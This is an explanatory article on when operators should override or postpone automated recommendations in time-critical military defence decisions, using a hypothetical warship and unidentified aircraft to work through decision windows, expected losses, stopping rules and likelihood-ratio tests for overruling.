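# Overriding and postponing AI recommendations in time-critical defence decisions

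## What it means to override or postpone a recommendation

Armed forces use software to sort sensor data and propose responses, such as treating a radar track as hostile, firing a particular weapon or adding a building to a target list. A recommendation here is an action or classification that a system proposes to a person who can still change the outcome. That person is the operator, regardless of rank. The decision window is the time between the recommendation's appearance and the last moment at which the operator's answer can take effect.

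In a hypothetical case, an aircraft that does not answer radio calls flies towards a warship. The ship's combat system classifies it as hostile and recommends a missile launch. If the officer at the console accepts the recommendation, the ship fires. She can also override it, or postpone the decision while a colleague calls the aircraft again or another sensor checks its height.

To override, or overrule, a system is to replace or cancel what it recommends or has begun. An override may be the less cautious choice, as when an officer orders a launch against an aircraft that the software has labelled a civil airliner.

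Postponing a recommendation means holding the decision open for a limited time to get more information. A hold with no end amounts to a refusal, and a hold during which nobody learns anything only uses up the decision window. An officer who says nothing may be postponing or may not have seen the recommendation, and the software cannot distinguish between the two unless she has a way to signal that she is postponing.

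Operators usually override a recommendation because they have relevant information that the system did not use. For example, the officer may have just heard from a port that a medical flight left late and with a faulty radio. Such gaps are normal. Cummings (2006) wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer advice can be misleading because automation models cannot account for every relevant condition. In the division of work described in a UK government concept note published in May 2024, people supply context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and generate recommendations. The note adds that an adversary may deliberately hide information, and that people may be able to form some idea of what is missing, which is harder for machines.

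### Four kinds of override

The word "override" covers several acts, and they differ in how much remains open afterwards.

Cancelling a proposal is the mildest way to override a recommendation. The officer rejects the launch, but the aircraft stays on the display, and she can still fire a few seconds later if the evidence changes.

Substituting another action takes more work, because the operator must have an alternative ready. She might order a radio warning or a change of course, or she might agree with the system that the aircraft is a threat but choose a different weapon. CBS News reported that US crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what. The missiles they fired could cost as much as $4 million each, while some of the drones they shot down cost about $10,000.

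Whether an officer can stop an action under way depends on the weapon. If a launch sequence has begun but the missile is still on board, the officer may be able to stop it completely. Once the missile is in the air, the officer can stop it only if it accepts an abort command and a radio link can carry that command. Cummings described cruise missiles, then in development, that operators could redirect in flight to a new target within minutes, whereas they cannot redirect a gun shell after firing it.

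Shutting down a whole function is the least selective of these acts. If the officer switches off automatic engagement because the software has misjudged one aircraft, she also removes the ship's fastest defence against all other airborne threats. A designer who provides only this switch forces the operator to choose between one probable error and a general loss of protection. A claim that an operator "can always override" a system should specify which of these acts the controls allow, and until when.

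### Consent control and veto control

When an operator does not respond to a recommendation, what happens next depends on whether the system is under consent or veto control. Under consent control, the system acts only if the operator approves, while under veto control it acts unless the operator stops it in time.

Overriding and postponing both appear on a scale of degrees of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The version in common use has ten levels, and most disputes about overrides concern the middle ones. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at levels 2 and 3 it offers a full or narrowed set of options. From level 8 upwards it acts and gives the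 person less and less information, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

| Level | What the system does | If the operator gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action, which the operator must carry out | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggested action if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | The system acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The system has already acted |

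Levels 4 and 5 are both forms of consent control, but they differ in how much the officer has to do. At level 4 she has to operate the launch controls herself, while at level 5 one keystroke is enough. Level 6 is veto control. At level 7 she can at most stop what has begun or limit the next action.

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the result of inattention, even though the officer sees the same proposal on the same screen and may have the same number of seconds. If she is distracted, confused or injured under consent control, the ship does not fire and a real attacker may hit it, whereas under veto control the ship fires and the aircraft may turn out to be an airliner. The step also changes postponement, because she can wait under consent control without touching anything, but under veto control the countdown runs while she thinks. She can then postpone only if the designers have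 given her a way to pause it. Otherwise, she must either let the launch go ahead or veto it outright.

Engineers have other names for these arrangements. Cummings called the US Army's Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system, a "management-by-exception" system, in which operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, contrast management by exception with "management by consent". Policy papers tend to describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but the meanings of these terms vary. Cowen and Williams describe a human on the loop as someone who controls only the planning of the autonomy. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, say the phrase normally refers to an operator who monitors a system and can intervene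 in real time. A buyer who requires a "human on the loop" could therefore get either arrangement.

The scale ranks systems by who has the authority to act, and it covers very little about whether the operator understands the proposal. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to O'Reilly, the original report was never meant to. An assessor who knows that a system is at level 6 knows what happens if the operator does not respond, but whether that level is sensible depends on the task and, above all, on the time available.

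### Where systems make recommendations, and how fast

Ship defence has some of the shortest decision windows on public record. From October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney defended itself and merchant vessels in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). In that time, according to Task & Purpose, the crew had to detect the missile, determine whether it was inbound and decide how to engage it. In an interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, an admiral put the speed of such a missile at about 3,000 miles an hour, which is seven and a half miles in nine seconds and almost 17 miles in 20.

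On land, Patriot crews had a similar amount of time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with ten seconds to use their veto. Much of what is known about overrides comes from systems like these, which are older than today's machine learning. The operator's position is similar whether the system follows rules that engineers wrote or a model that they trained. She sees a conclusion, has a few seconds to respond, and cannot retrace the computation behind it.

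Decision time varies more in counter-drone defence. CBS News mentioned drones alongside ballistic missiles when it described crews with only seconds to decide, but Robertson told reporters that the ballistic missile was far faster than anything else his ship faced. The time available depends largely on how far away the crew detects the drone. At an assumed 100 miles an hour, a drone detected ten miles away arrives in six minutes, while one detected half a mile away arrives in 18 seconds. Officers also have less time for each drone when they face several in one engagement, as the Carney did in December 2023 when it shot down 14.

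Palantir's Maven Smart System is a software platform that US forces use for targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The system recommends an order as well as a set of targets, so a reviewer can override it by moving a target down the list. Postponing a strike often makes little difference when the target is a fixed installation, which will still be there the next day, but a vehicle may have moved.

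One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the rate for a whole headquarters, not the time anyone spent on a single target. If 50 reviewers had shared the work equally around the clock, each target would have had 72 minutes of one person's attention. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the platform, for a rate of 5,000 targets in a day, which would have given the same 50 people about 14 minutes for each. Physics sets the time limit in missile defence, but the limit for a target list depends largely on the length of the queue and the number of people reading it, both of which a commander can change.

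### What the power to intervene costs

In all of these settings, giving people more power to intervene slows reactions, but giving them less time to decide makes rushed answers more likely. The power to intervene also offers no protection if people never use it.

How much an approval step matters depends heavily on the time available. If reading and approving a proposal takes six seconds, it uses two-thirds of a nine-second engagement but less than one per cent of a 14-minute review. Requiring this step would be reckless for a ship's crew under missile attack, but it would barely delay a targeting staff. Boardman and McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, accept that live supervision may be impossible where responses must be too fast for it, as in point defence, the close-in protection of a single ship or site. Commanders then have to exercise control earlier, by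 setting limits on where, when and against what the system may act.

Cowen and Williams reach a similar division from the opposite side. They favour consent control, except when the time available approaches zero, because it keeps the operator actively engaged. Their paper is a defence contractor's proposal, with testing still to come, so it offers a reasonable argument but no test results. It does not settle the hard cases in between, where a crew has perhaps 20 seconds or a minute and could use either arrangement.

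According to the UK government note, urgency can affect both the speed and the accuracy of human decisions. An operator with less time still decides by pressing a key, but she exercises less judgement because she has less chance to recall the message about the medical flight or connect it with the track on her screen.

A formal power to intervene can fail to protect anyone. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which organisations include a person mainly to satisfy a policy requirement, and that person lacks the time, understanding or means to affect what the system does. That person may still be blamed afterwards. A NATO team whose work they build on treated control as a matter of degree along six dimensions: freedom to choose among the possible actions, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system,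 and ability to predict what it will do. An override button provides some of the ability to change the system's behaviour, but the other five dimensions depend on displays, training, staffing and the decision window.

Even an operator who has all six can use the power badly, by overriding too rarely or too often. Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or its lack of output, when other available evidence should have led to a different choice. Cummings described it as a tendency to disregard or not search for contradictory information once a person has accepted a computer's solution as correct.

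Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's output when following it would have been the better choice. An officer who has seen the software raise several false alarms may dismiss the next alarm even though it is real and the evidence on her screen supports it.

The same software can make operators too deferential or too distrustful. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to defer too much to language models because the recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates and ranked targets. They also warn that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and that people in the field bypass systems they do not trust. Their article is a commentary and does not measure how often either happens, but both risks affect how an assessor should interpret override rates. A low rate may mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them, and a high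 rate may mean that operators are alert or that they are dismissing recommendations without considering them. The assessor therefore also needs to know what other evidence the operators had at the time and whether their decisions were right.

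## How long a decision can wait, and when waiting is worth it

An officer considering postponing a recommendation needs to know when an order would come too late to work, and whether anything she could learn before then would change her mind. In the example of the warship and the unidentified aircraft, she can work out both by arithmetic. The numbers in that example are hypothetical and chosen to keep the sums simple.

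### Counting back from the last useful order

The ship's radar detects the aircraft 40 km away, closing at 250 metres a second, about the speed of a cruising airliner. The ship's interceptor missile flies at 750 metres a second and has to hit the aircraft at least 5 km from the ship. The combat system makes its recommendation 10 seconds after detection, and the missile launches 5 seconds after the officer orders it.

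The aircraft takes 140 seconds to cover the 35 km to the 5 km line. The interceptor needs almost 7 seconds to reach that line, and the launch uses another 5. Subtracting both leaves 128 seconds after detection as the moment of the last useful order. In general:

last useful order = (detection distance − minimum distance) ÷ closing speed − minimum distance ÷ interceptor speed − launch time

Because the recommendation appears at 10 seconds, the decision window is 118 seconds.

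Interceptors sometimes miss, however, and a crew may want time for a second attempt. The review *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes a strategy called "shoot-look-shoot", in which defenders fire, check whether they have stopped the threat, and fire again if they have not. The officer must give the second order by 128 seconds, so if the check takes 10 seconds, the first interceptor must reach the aircraft by 118 seconds. The aircraft is then 10.4 km away. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to launch and 14 seconds to fly that distance, so the officer must order the first shot by 99 seconds.

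| Seconds after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The recommendation appears |
| 99 | Last order that leaves time for a second shot |
| 128 | Last useful order |
| 140 | The aircraft reaches the 5 km line |

Between 99 and 128 seconds, she can still fire but can no longer correct a miss. A countdown that ran only to 128 seconds would not show her that she lost the ability to correct a miss at 99.

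A faster threat leaves far less time to decide. If the radar detects a missile at 30 km, closing at 750 metres a second, the missile reaches the 5 km line in 33 seconds. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time, the launch time and the 10 seconds for the recommendation leaves the officer about 12 seconds to decide. Shoot-look-shoot is impossible here, because she would have had to order the first shot some 22 seconds before the radar detected the missile. If she wanted to use two interceptors, she would have to fire them together.

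The formula also shows which improvements help. An extra kilometre of detection range adds 4 seconds against the aircraft but only 1.3 against the missile. Software that forms its recommendation one second sooner adds one second in both cases, which hardly matters in the aircraft's 118-second window but is worth having in the missile's 12-second window. Doubling the interceptor's speed makes the last useful order against the aircraft only 3 seconds later, but it makes the second-shot deadline 11 seconds later because the first interceptor has farther to fly.

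This assumes the aircraft has to come within 5 km to do harm. If it carries a missile it can release at 20 km, the ship must hit the aircraft before that point, and the last useful order comes at 48 seconds. The deadline then depends partly on whether the aircraft is hostile and what it carries, neither of which the officer knows.

Engineers do similar calculations for real proposals. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) examined a plan by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for satellites that would ram long-range missiles while their rocket motors were still burning. He assumed a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds. Early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect such a missile for the first 30 seconds, and tracking it well enough to aim takes about 15 more, so the defence could fire no earlier than 45 seconds after launch. The interceptor has to strike 5 seconds before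 the motor burns out, which leaves it 130 seconds to fly. Wright compared this with firing at 75 seconds, which allows 30 seconds to decide but reduces the flying time to 100 seconds.

A shorter flight requires a faster interceptor and more fuel. In the more favourable of the two satellite arrangements Wright studied, the 30 seconds raise the mass of each satellite from 855 kg to 2,490 kg. In the other arrangement, an interceptor with the acceleration he assumed cannot reach the edge of its area in time. The company had spoken of satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg.

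Even so, Wright did not recommend firing at 45 seconds. In the 15 seconds after detection, the missile travels less than 10 km, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds, it has travelled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which confirms whether it uses solid or liquid fuel. A defence that fired at once could waste one of the few interceptors within reach on a missile that posed no serious threat. Waiting the extra 30 seconds is therefore worthwhile if the information gained matters more than the time lost.

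### The value of waiting

Suppose the evidence so far gives an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile. A commander has set the loss from shooting at an airliner at 300 and the loss from letting a hostile aircraft through at 100. One shot stops a hostile aircraft 70% of the time, and two shots stop it 91% of the time if the cause of the first miss does not also affect the second shot. Before deciding, the officer can have a colleague call the aircraft by radio. Experience suggests that 70% of airliners and 5% of hostile aircraft answer.

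The expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If she fires now, the 20% chance that the aircraft is an airliner contributes 60. The 80% chance that it is hostile contributes 7.2, because a hostile aircraft survives both shots 9% of the time. The total is 67.2, compared with 80 if she never fires, so the recommendation to fire is correct if she has to choose at once.

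In 100 such encounters, the officer would expect to meet 20 airliners and 80 hostile aircraft. If she calls them, 14 airliners and 4 hostile aircraft would answer. Only 4 of the 18 aircraft that answer are hostile, so she should hold fire on those. The other 82 aircraft, 6 airliners and 76 hostile, stay silent. Silence therefore raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 80% to 93%, and she should fire. She still makes mistakes, but far fewer than she would without the call. The average loss is 28.8, of which 4 comes from the 4 hostile aircraft that answered, 18 from the 6 silent airliners, and 6.8 from the hostile aircraft that survive two shots.

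If the result of the call arrives after 99 seconds, she has only one shot left, and more of the silent attackers survive. If it arrives after 128 seconds, it can no longer help.

| What the officer does | Expected loss | Value compared with firing now |
|---|---|---|
| Fires now, with two shots available | 67.2 | – |
| Waits for the call, two shots left | 28.8 | 38.4 |
| Waits for the call, one shot left | 44.8 | 22.4 |
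| Waits too long to fire | 80 | −12.8 |

The value of waiting is the expected loss avoided by learning more before acting, minus the expected loss caused by the delay. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two parts by imagining a decision maker who delays without using what she learns while waiting. An officer who chose now but acted with one shot left would do best to hold fire, at an expected loss of 80. Delay alone therefore adds 12.8 to her expected loss compared with firing now. The call reduces the 80 to 44.8, a gain of 35.2, and subtracting the 12.8 leaves the 22.4 in the table. With two shots left, the delay adds no loss, so the whole 38.4 is gain.

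At an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile, she should fire with two shots but hold fire with one, because a launch with one shot is less effective against an attacker and just as dangerous to an airliner. With two shots, firing is the better choice if the chance of a hostile aircraft exceeds 300 in 391, or 77%. With one shot, the threshold is 300 in 370, or 81%. If 99 seconds pass and she has learned nothing, the evidence that justified a launch a moment earlier no longer does. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, found the same effect in emergency medicine, where a doctor needs to be more certain of the diagnosis to justify a dangerous treatment as delay reduces its benefit. An urgent decision should therefore require stronger evidence when delay has made the action less effective, although urgency is often taken to excuse weaker evidence.

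The thresholds also show when a call is pointless. Suppose the officer is already 98% sure that the aircraft is hostile. In 1,000 such encounters, 14 airliners and 49 hostile aircraft would answer, so an aircraft that answers is still hostile 78% of the time. That is just above the 77% threshold, so she would fire whether or not it answered. Waiting gains nothing while two shots remain, and waiting past 99 seconds raises the expected loss from 14.8 to 34.6. If she is less than about 51% sure that the aircraft is hostile, even silence would not justify firing. The call is worth waiting for only between those limits, and it's worth most to an officer who is close to changing her mind.

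Between 90% and 98%, whether she should wait depends on when the result would arrive. At 90%, she should wait if it would arrive before 99 seconds, which lowers the expected loss from 38.1 to 21.2. If it would arrive later, she should fire now, because waiting would raise the expected loss to 39.2. A standing instruction to always call first, or never to call first, would be wrong in one of these cases.

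Liu and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained software to order stock. A cheap supplier stopped taking orders before an improved demand forecast arrived, while a more expensive, flexible supplier stayed open. When late orders carried no surcharge, it made sense to settle the cheap order first and leave the flexible one until the forecast came. Software with that rule built in did better in tests than software that could order from either supplier early. But once late orders became expensive enough, a rule of always deferring did worse than no rule. The experiments covered stock, cash transfers and mazes, so they aren't direct evidence about weapons, but the officer's rule is similar. At 99 seconds she is about to lose the chance to fire a first shot and still have time for a second, so she has to decide then whether to take it. She can decide later whether to fire a single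 shot.

These figures assume that the officer makes the best choice once the call is over. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) proposed two measures of what delay costs, one for a decision maker who later chooses well and one that allows for a poor choice. If the officer misreads the result of the call one time in ten, and so fires when she should hold or holds when she should fire, the expected loss from waiting with two shots left rises from 28.8 to 37.8, still much lower than the loss from firing now. Waiting would stop being worthwhile if she misread the result about 43% of the time, or 30% with one shot left.

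### When to stop looking

An officer can usually try other things besides a radio call, and so has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and act. Mathematicians call the general problem optimal stopping. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) traces its statistical side to Abraham Wald, who worked out how to test a hypothesis without fixing the number of observations beforehand. At each point the decision maker compares the expected loss from acting now with the loss from making one more observation plus the expected loss afterwards. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on computing stopping rules, points out that the same evidence may call for a different action near the deadline, because fewer observations remain.

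If the colleague can call again when nobody answers, and each call has the same chance of success, the later calls are worth much less than the first.

| Calls the officer is prepared to make | Expected loss | Gain from the last of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2 | – |
| 1 | 28.8 | 38.4 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 0 |

By the fourth call, she is so sure the aircraft is hostile that an answer would not change her decision. If each call takes 30 seconds and the first begins when the recommendation appears, the third ends at 100 seconds, one second after the second-shot deadline. The third call then results in a loss of 13.9 instead of a gain of 0.5, so she should stop after two.

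Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, found a similar decline in a different model. Their decision maker chooses between a reward of known size and one whose size it can learn only through noisy observations. It must move some distance to collect either. Delay was often the best policy when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting carried little penalty. Each successive observation shifts the estimate less. The most that another observation can add after *j* of them is σ ÷ √(2π*j*(*j* + 1)), where σ measures the noise in a single observation.

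In the worked example, the second observation can add at most 0.141 and the ninth at most 0.0235. Waiting for one more observation carries a penalty of 0.05, while immediately choosing the option that looks better can never lose more than about 0.0253. The difference between those two figures, 0.0247, is more than the ninth observation can add, so no observation after the eighth can affect the decision. A designer could use a bound like this to decide before an engagement how many sensor readings are worth waiting for. The proof assumes that readings arrive at regular intervals with independent errors of constant size, and that the penalty for waiting is large enough compared with the loss from deciding at once.

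Wang and colleagues also let the quality of observation depend on position. Moving towards the uncertain reward could then be the better choice even when the known one looked slightly better, because a closer look might reverse that judgement. A ship might send a helicopter towards the aircraft for the same reason. Wang and colleagues mention aircraft collision avoidance as a practical case, where it can be best to delay an instruction to climb or descend until it is clear which is right.

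A computer can also apply a stopping rule to its own calculations. Protos, a medical program built by Horvitz and Rutledge, repeatedly estimated whether more computing would improve its advice by more than the delay would harm the patient. When a severe breathing disorder would quickly become harder to treat, it stopped after 20 seconds and advised against the dangerous treatment. With the same evidence but a slower decline, it continued for 40 seconds and proved that this advice was right. A complete analysis would have given the same advice in the urgent case, although Horvitz and Rutledge note that this does not always happen.

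To save time, Protos evaluated only one further step at a time, which can end a search too early. When the aircraft is 98% likely to be hostile, the radio call alone has no value to the officer, and neither would a second, equally reliable check. A program that evaluated them one at a time would therefore recommend neither. But if both could be completed before 99 seconds and both indicated an airliner, the probability that the aircraft was hostile would fall to 20% and she would hold fire. Together, the two checks reduce the expected loss of 14.8 by 2.7.

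So far the officer has known her deadline. Horvitz and Seiver distinguish losses that grow steadily, as with a bleeding patient, from losses that begin at a deadline, whose timing may be fixed or uncertain. The ship faces an uncertain deadline if some attackers can release a missile at 20 km. Suppose a quarter of them can, and the result of the radio call comes at 60 seconds, too late to stop those attackers. Waiting is still the better choice, but its value falls from 38.4 to 25.3. That value reaches zero when about 73% of attackers carry such a missile.

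Campbell and colleagues studied decisions with a random deadline, after which it is too late to act. The deadline may come sooner when acting would have been right, just as a strong job candidate is likely to accept another offer sooner than a weak one. The best policy is to act as soon as the evidence reaches a threshold, which changes over time. Without further assumptions, they could not show that the threshold always moves in one direction, or even that it moves smoothly. This is a reason to doubt any simple rule that an officer should require steadily less evidence as time runs out.

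Their model also offers no benefit from deciding before the deadline not to act, compared with letting the chance lapse. So the officer need not declare the aircraft harmless at 40 seconds just because it seems harmless then. She can hold fire and keep watching. The model leaves out the value of her attention elsewhere, which may be high on a busy ship.

### When showing more information costs time

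Some useful facts are already in the system when the recommendation appears, and the officer needs time only to read them. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a way to judge whether to display such a fact. Their example was Vista, a program that helped engineers at NASA's Mission Control monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Vista replaced a display crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, an engineer had to decide whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too soon could force it to ditch in the ocean.

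In this model, utility depends on the action, the true state of the engine and the time of the action. The expected value of revealed information is how much seeing an extra item would improve the operator's best choice, judged by everything the system holds. If the item would not change what she does, its value is zero, however relevant it may look.

Suppose the warship's log records that another ship called the aircraft a few minutes earlier, and that this record is as reliable as a new call. If the aircraft answered, the chance that it is hostile, given all the evidence, is 22%. An officer who sees only the original 80% estimate will fire, at an expected loss of 235. If she sees the record, she will hold fire, at an expected loss of 22, so showing it to her reduces the expected loss by 213. If the aircraft did not answer, the chance that it is hostile is 93% and she will fire either way,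 so showing her the record does not change the expected loss.

The system already holds the record, so it can compute the benefit of that item for that decision. The value of making the radio call, by contrast, had to be averaged over the possible answers because nobody yet knew the actual one.

Because reading takes time, Horvitz and Barry subtracted the effect of any delay from the value of showing an item to get its net value. If the officer starts reading the record of the unanswered call at 95 seconds and finishes at 105, she has lost the second shot and learned nothing that changes her choice. The net value of showing her the record is about −19.5. At 20 seconds, the delay from reading it would have done no harm. A display may therefore need to show less as the second-shot deadline approaches, or at least put items that could reverse the decision ahead of those that only support it.

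The calculation so far assumes the operator has ideal judgement. A third measure, the expected value of displayed information, instead uses an estimate of what a real operator is likely to do and how long she will take. If a designer expects officers to notice the answered call only half the time, and to fire otherwise, the value of displaying it drops from 213 to about 107. Horvitz and Barry needed models of less experienced engineers for this measure. Expert trainers put a great deal of work into building them, starting from the expert model and deleting distinctions that trainees did not make. Horvitz and Barry thought the simpler measure was better suited to live operations, where experts made the decisions, and that the third was mainly useful for training.

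Vista went into service in 1993, when Horvitz and Barry were adding highlighting based on the value of revealed information. They reported enthusiasm among experts and trainees, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a count of better or faster decisions. Their method also evaluates every item by the system's own evidence, so it would give no weight to the officer's message about a delayed medical flight, which the software has never received. Horvitz and Barry hoped that later systems would estimate when a person was likely to understand a situation better than the program did.

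### When a wait misleads

The arguments so far for waiting all depend on the new evidence being what the officer thinks it is, but in combat the attacker may be supplying that evidence.

A hostile pilot who knows that airliners answer the radio can answer too. Suppose 70% of hostile aircraft now do so, the same share as airliners, but the officer still believes the old figure of 5%. She will hold fire whenever an aircraft answers. She expects waiting to reduce her expected loss by 38.4, but it raises it by 9, from 67.2 if she fires at once to 76.2. Waiting and firing at once have equal expected losses when 58% of hostile aircraft answer. Above that share, she should stop treating an answer as a reason to hold fire, but she can know this only if someone has kept the 5% estimate up to date. A code that an attacker could not easily copy would be a better reason to wait than a radio answer.

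An attacker can delay a decision without lying. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) analyses a game in which one party decides what evidence to release over time and the other decides when to stop waiting and act. The first party can release inconclusive news that is just useful enough to leave the second indifferent between acting and waiting. A series of these "plot twists" can delay even a fully rational person who knows what the first party is doing. How much suspense the first party should create depends on whether it prefers a predictable delay to a gamble on a long or short one.

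*Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that a sender can influence what a receiver believes by controlling only the timing of true updates. In the paper's model, the sender chooses how often to send updates in each state of a changing situation, which raises the share of time for which the receiver believes what the sender wants. For example, an intruder might report its position promptly while flying away from the ship and slowly after turning towards it.

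Both models assume that the receiver knows the sender's policy and can ignore the messages, so on average the receiver does no worse than without them. That guarantee doesn't extend to an air defence officer who has to guess the policy. She also tends to receive requests for delay one at a time, and each may look reasonable. If a pilot asks for 20 seconds to check his transponder, and then for another 20, the two delays use almost half of the 89 seconds she had before the second-shot deadline. Before granting the second request, she should ask what reply would make her hold fire and whether an attacker could give it just as easily.

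Waiting can also fail without any deception, when a repeated observation adds no new information. The value of 9.1 for the second call in the table of repeated calls assumes that an airliner that missed the first call is as likely as any other to answer the next. If its radio is broken, it will miss both. After hearing silence again, the officer might raise her estimate that the aircraft is hostile from 93% to 98%, when it should stay at 93%. The same problem arises when a radar classifies an aircraft ten times with the same built-in error. The result by Wang and colleagues on the declining value of observations assumes that errors are independent, and errors that repeat make further observations worth even less. If the officer has time for one more check, a different sensor or radio frequency is likely to be more useful than repeating the same one.

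The officer still learns something from an unanswered radio call, because her colleague has called, listened and heard nothing. This differs from asking an air traffic centre on shore about the aircraft and getting no reply. Suppose the centre's reply would be as informative as the radio call, that it will arrive before 99 seconds or not at all, and that the link to the shore is equally likely to fail whoever is in the aircraft.

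| Plan | Expected loss if a reply is 50% likely | Expected loss if a reply is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Wait until 99 seconds, then fire if there is no reply | 48.0 | 59.5 |
| Wait for the reply, however long it takes | 54.4 | 69.8 |

If the officer sets a time limit, she does at least as well as if she had fired at once, because she still has both shots when the limit expires. Without a limit, she does worse than firing at once whenever the chance of a reply is below 25%. Setting a limit matters more than accurately estimating whether the reply will come, and she can set it when she first decides to wait, before she starts hoping for an answer.

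At 99 seconds, she might reconsider if she had reason to think the centre was merely slow. If she kept waiting, she would give up the second shot for a chance of hearing from the centre before 128 seconds. On these numbers, that would be worth it only if the chance were better than 36%.

A missing reply can also be evidence if the attacker can block it. If the link to the shore fails in 10% of encounters with airliners but in 40% of encounters with hostile aircraft, because some of them jam it, then its failure raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 80% to 94%. The officer would then be right to fire at 99 seconds with more confidence than she had at the start. But if the link fails equally often in both cases, she should not count the missing reply as another sign of an attack.

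## When the operator should overrule the recommendation

When an officer learns from a radio call or a message something the system did not use, she has to judge whether it is enough to set the recommendation aside. Official rules have given operators little help with this. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) found no specific guidelines in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons on how an operator should use the power to override. Probability theory supplies a method that takes one multiplication and one comparison.

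### Multiplying the odds

The method is easiest to follow in odds. An 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile means odds of 4 to 1, because 80 of every 100 such aircraft are hostile and 20 are not. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the target is hostile than if it is not. The rule is:

new odds = system's odds × likelihood ratio of the new evidence

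The officer knows of a medical flight on the aircraft's route. Suppose such a flight is due at that place and time in 20% of encounters with civilian aircraft but only 2% of encounters with hostile ones, where the match would be a coincidence. The evidence is ten times more likely if the aircraft is civilian, so its likelihood ratio (hostile to civilian) is 0.1.

She then compares the new odds with the odds at which firing becomes the better choice. With two shots left, the 77% threshold means odds of 300 to 91, or about 3.3 to 1. With one shot left, the 81% threshold means odds of about 4.3 to 1.

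| System's odds | Odds after the medical flight | Expected loss if she fires | Expected loss if she holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 216.9 | 28.6 |
| 49 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 58.3 | 83.1 |

If the odds were 4 to 1 against the aircraft being an airliner before counting the message, the operator should overrule the recommendation. If they were 49 to 1, she should let it stand, because the same message lowers them only to 4.9 to 1. If the aircraft also answered the radio, which is 14 times more likely for an airliner, the odds would fall to 0.35 to 1, and the two facts together would justify overruling the recommendation, though neither would alone.

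An operator can't know the exact likelihood ratio, but she rarely needs to. If the system gives odds of 4 to 1 that an aircraft is hostile, a new fact justifies overruling the recommendation if it is more than about 1.2 times as likely for a civil aircraft as for a hostile one. At 49 to 1, the fact must be about 15 times as likely. She can usually decide with a rough sense of whether the fact is weak, strong or overwhelming evidence, provided that she can see the system's odds. If the display shows only the word "hostile", she can't tell which of the two rows in the table applies.

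An officer who has only the system's label to go on has to rely on the system's record. Suppose one aircraft in five in these waters is hostile, and the system labels 80% of hostile aircraft and 5% of civil ones as hostile. A hostile aircraft is then 16 times as likely as a civil one to get the label, so the label raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile from 1:4 to 4:1. If a ceasefire cuts the hostile share to one in 11, the same label from the same software gives odds of only 1.6:1. An officer who knows about the ceasefire should overrule a recommendation to fire, even though she has no new information about this particular aircraft.

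The rule also applies to the less cautious override, which is firing when the system recommends holding fire. If the system gives odds of 1 to 4 that an aircraft is hostile, the operator needs evidence that is about 13 times more likely if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not before she launches. A vague unease about its course is not strong enough evidence, but a report that it has just fired on another ship probably is.

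An operator is sometimes justified in overruling a recommendation without new evidence, because she can accept the system's probability estimate but reject the values built into its recommendation. Suppose the designers set the software to recommend a launch whenever an aircraft is more likely hostile than not. It will then recommend firing when the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 2 to 1. If the commander considers shooting down a non-hostile aircraft more than twice as bad as failing to shoot down a hostile one, the officer should hold fire at those odds.

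### Counting the same evidence twice

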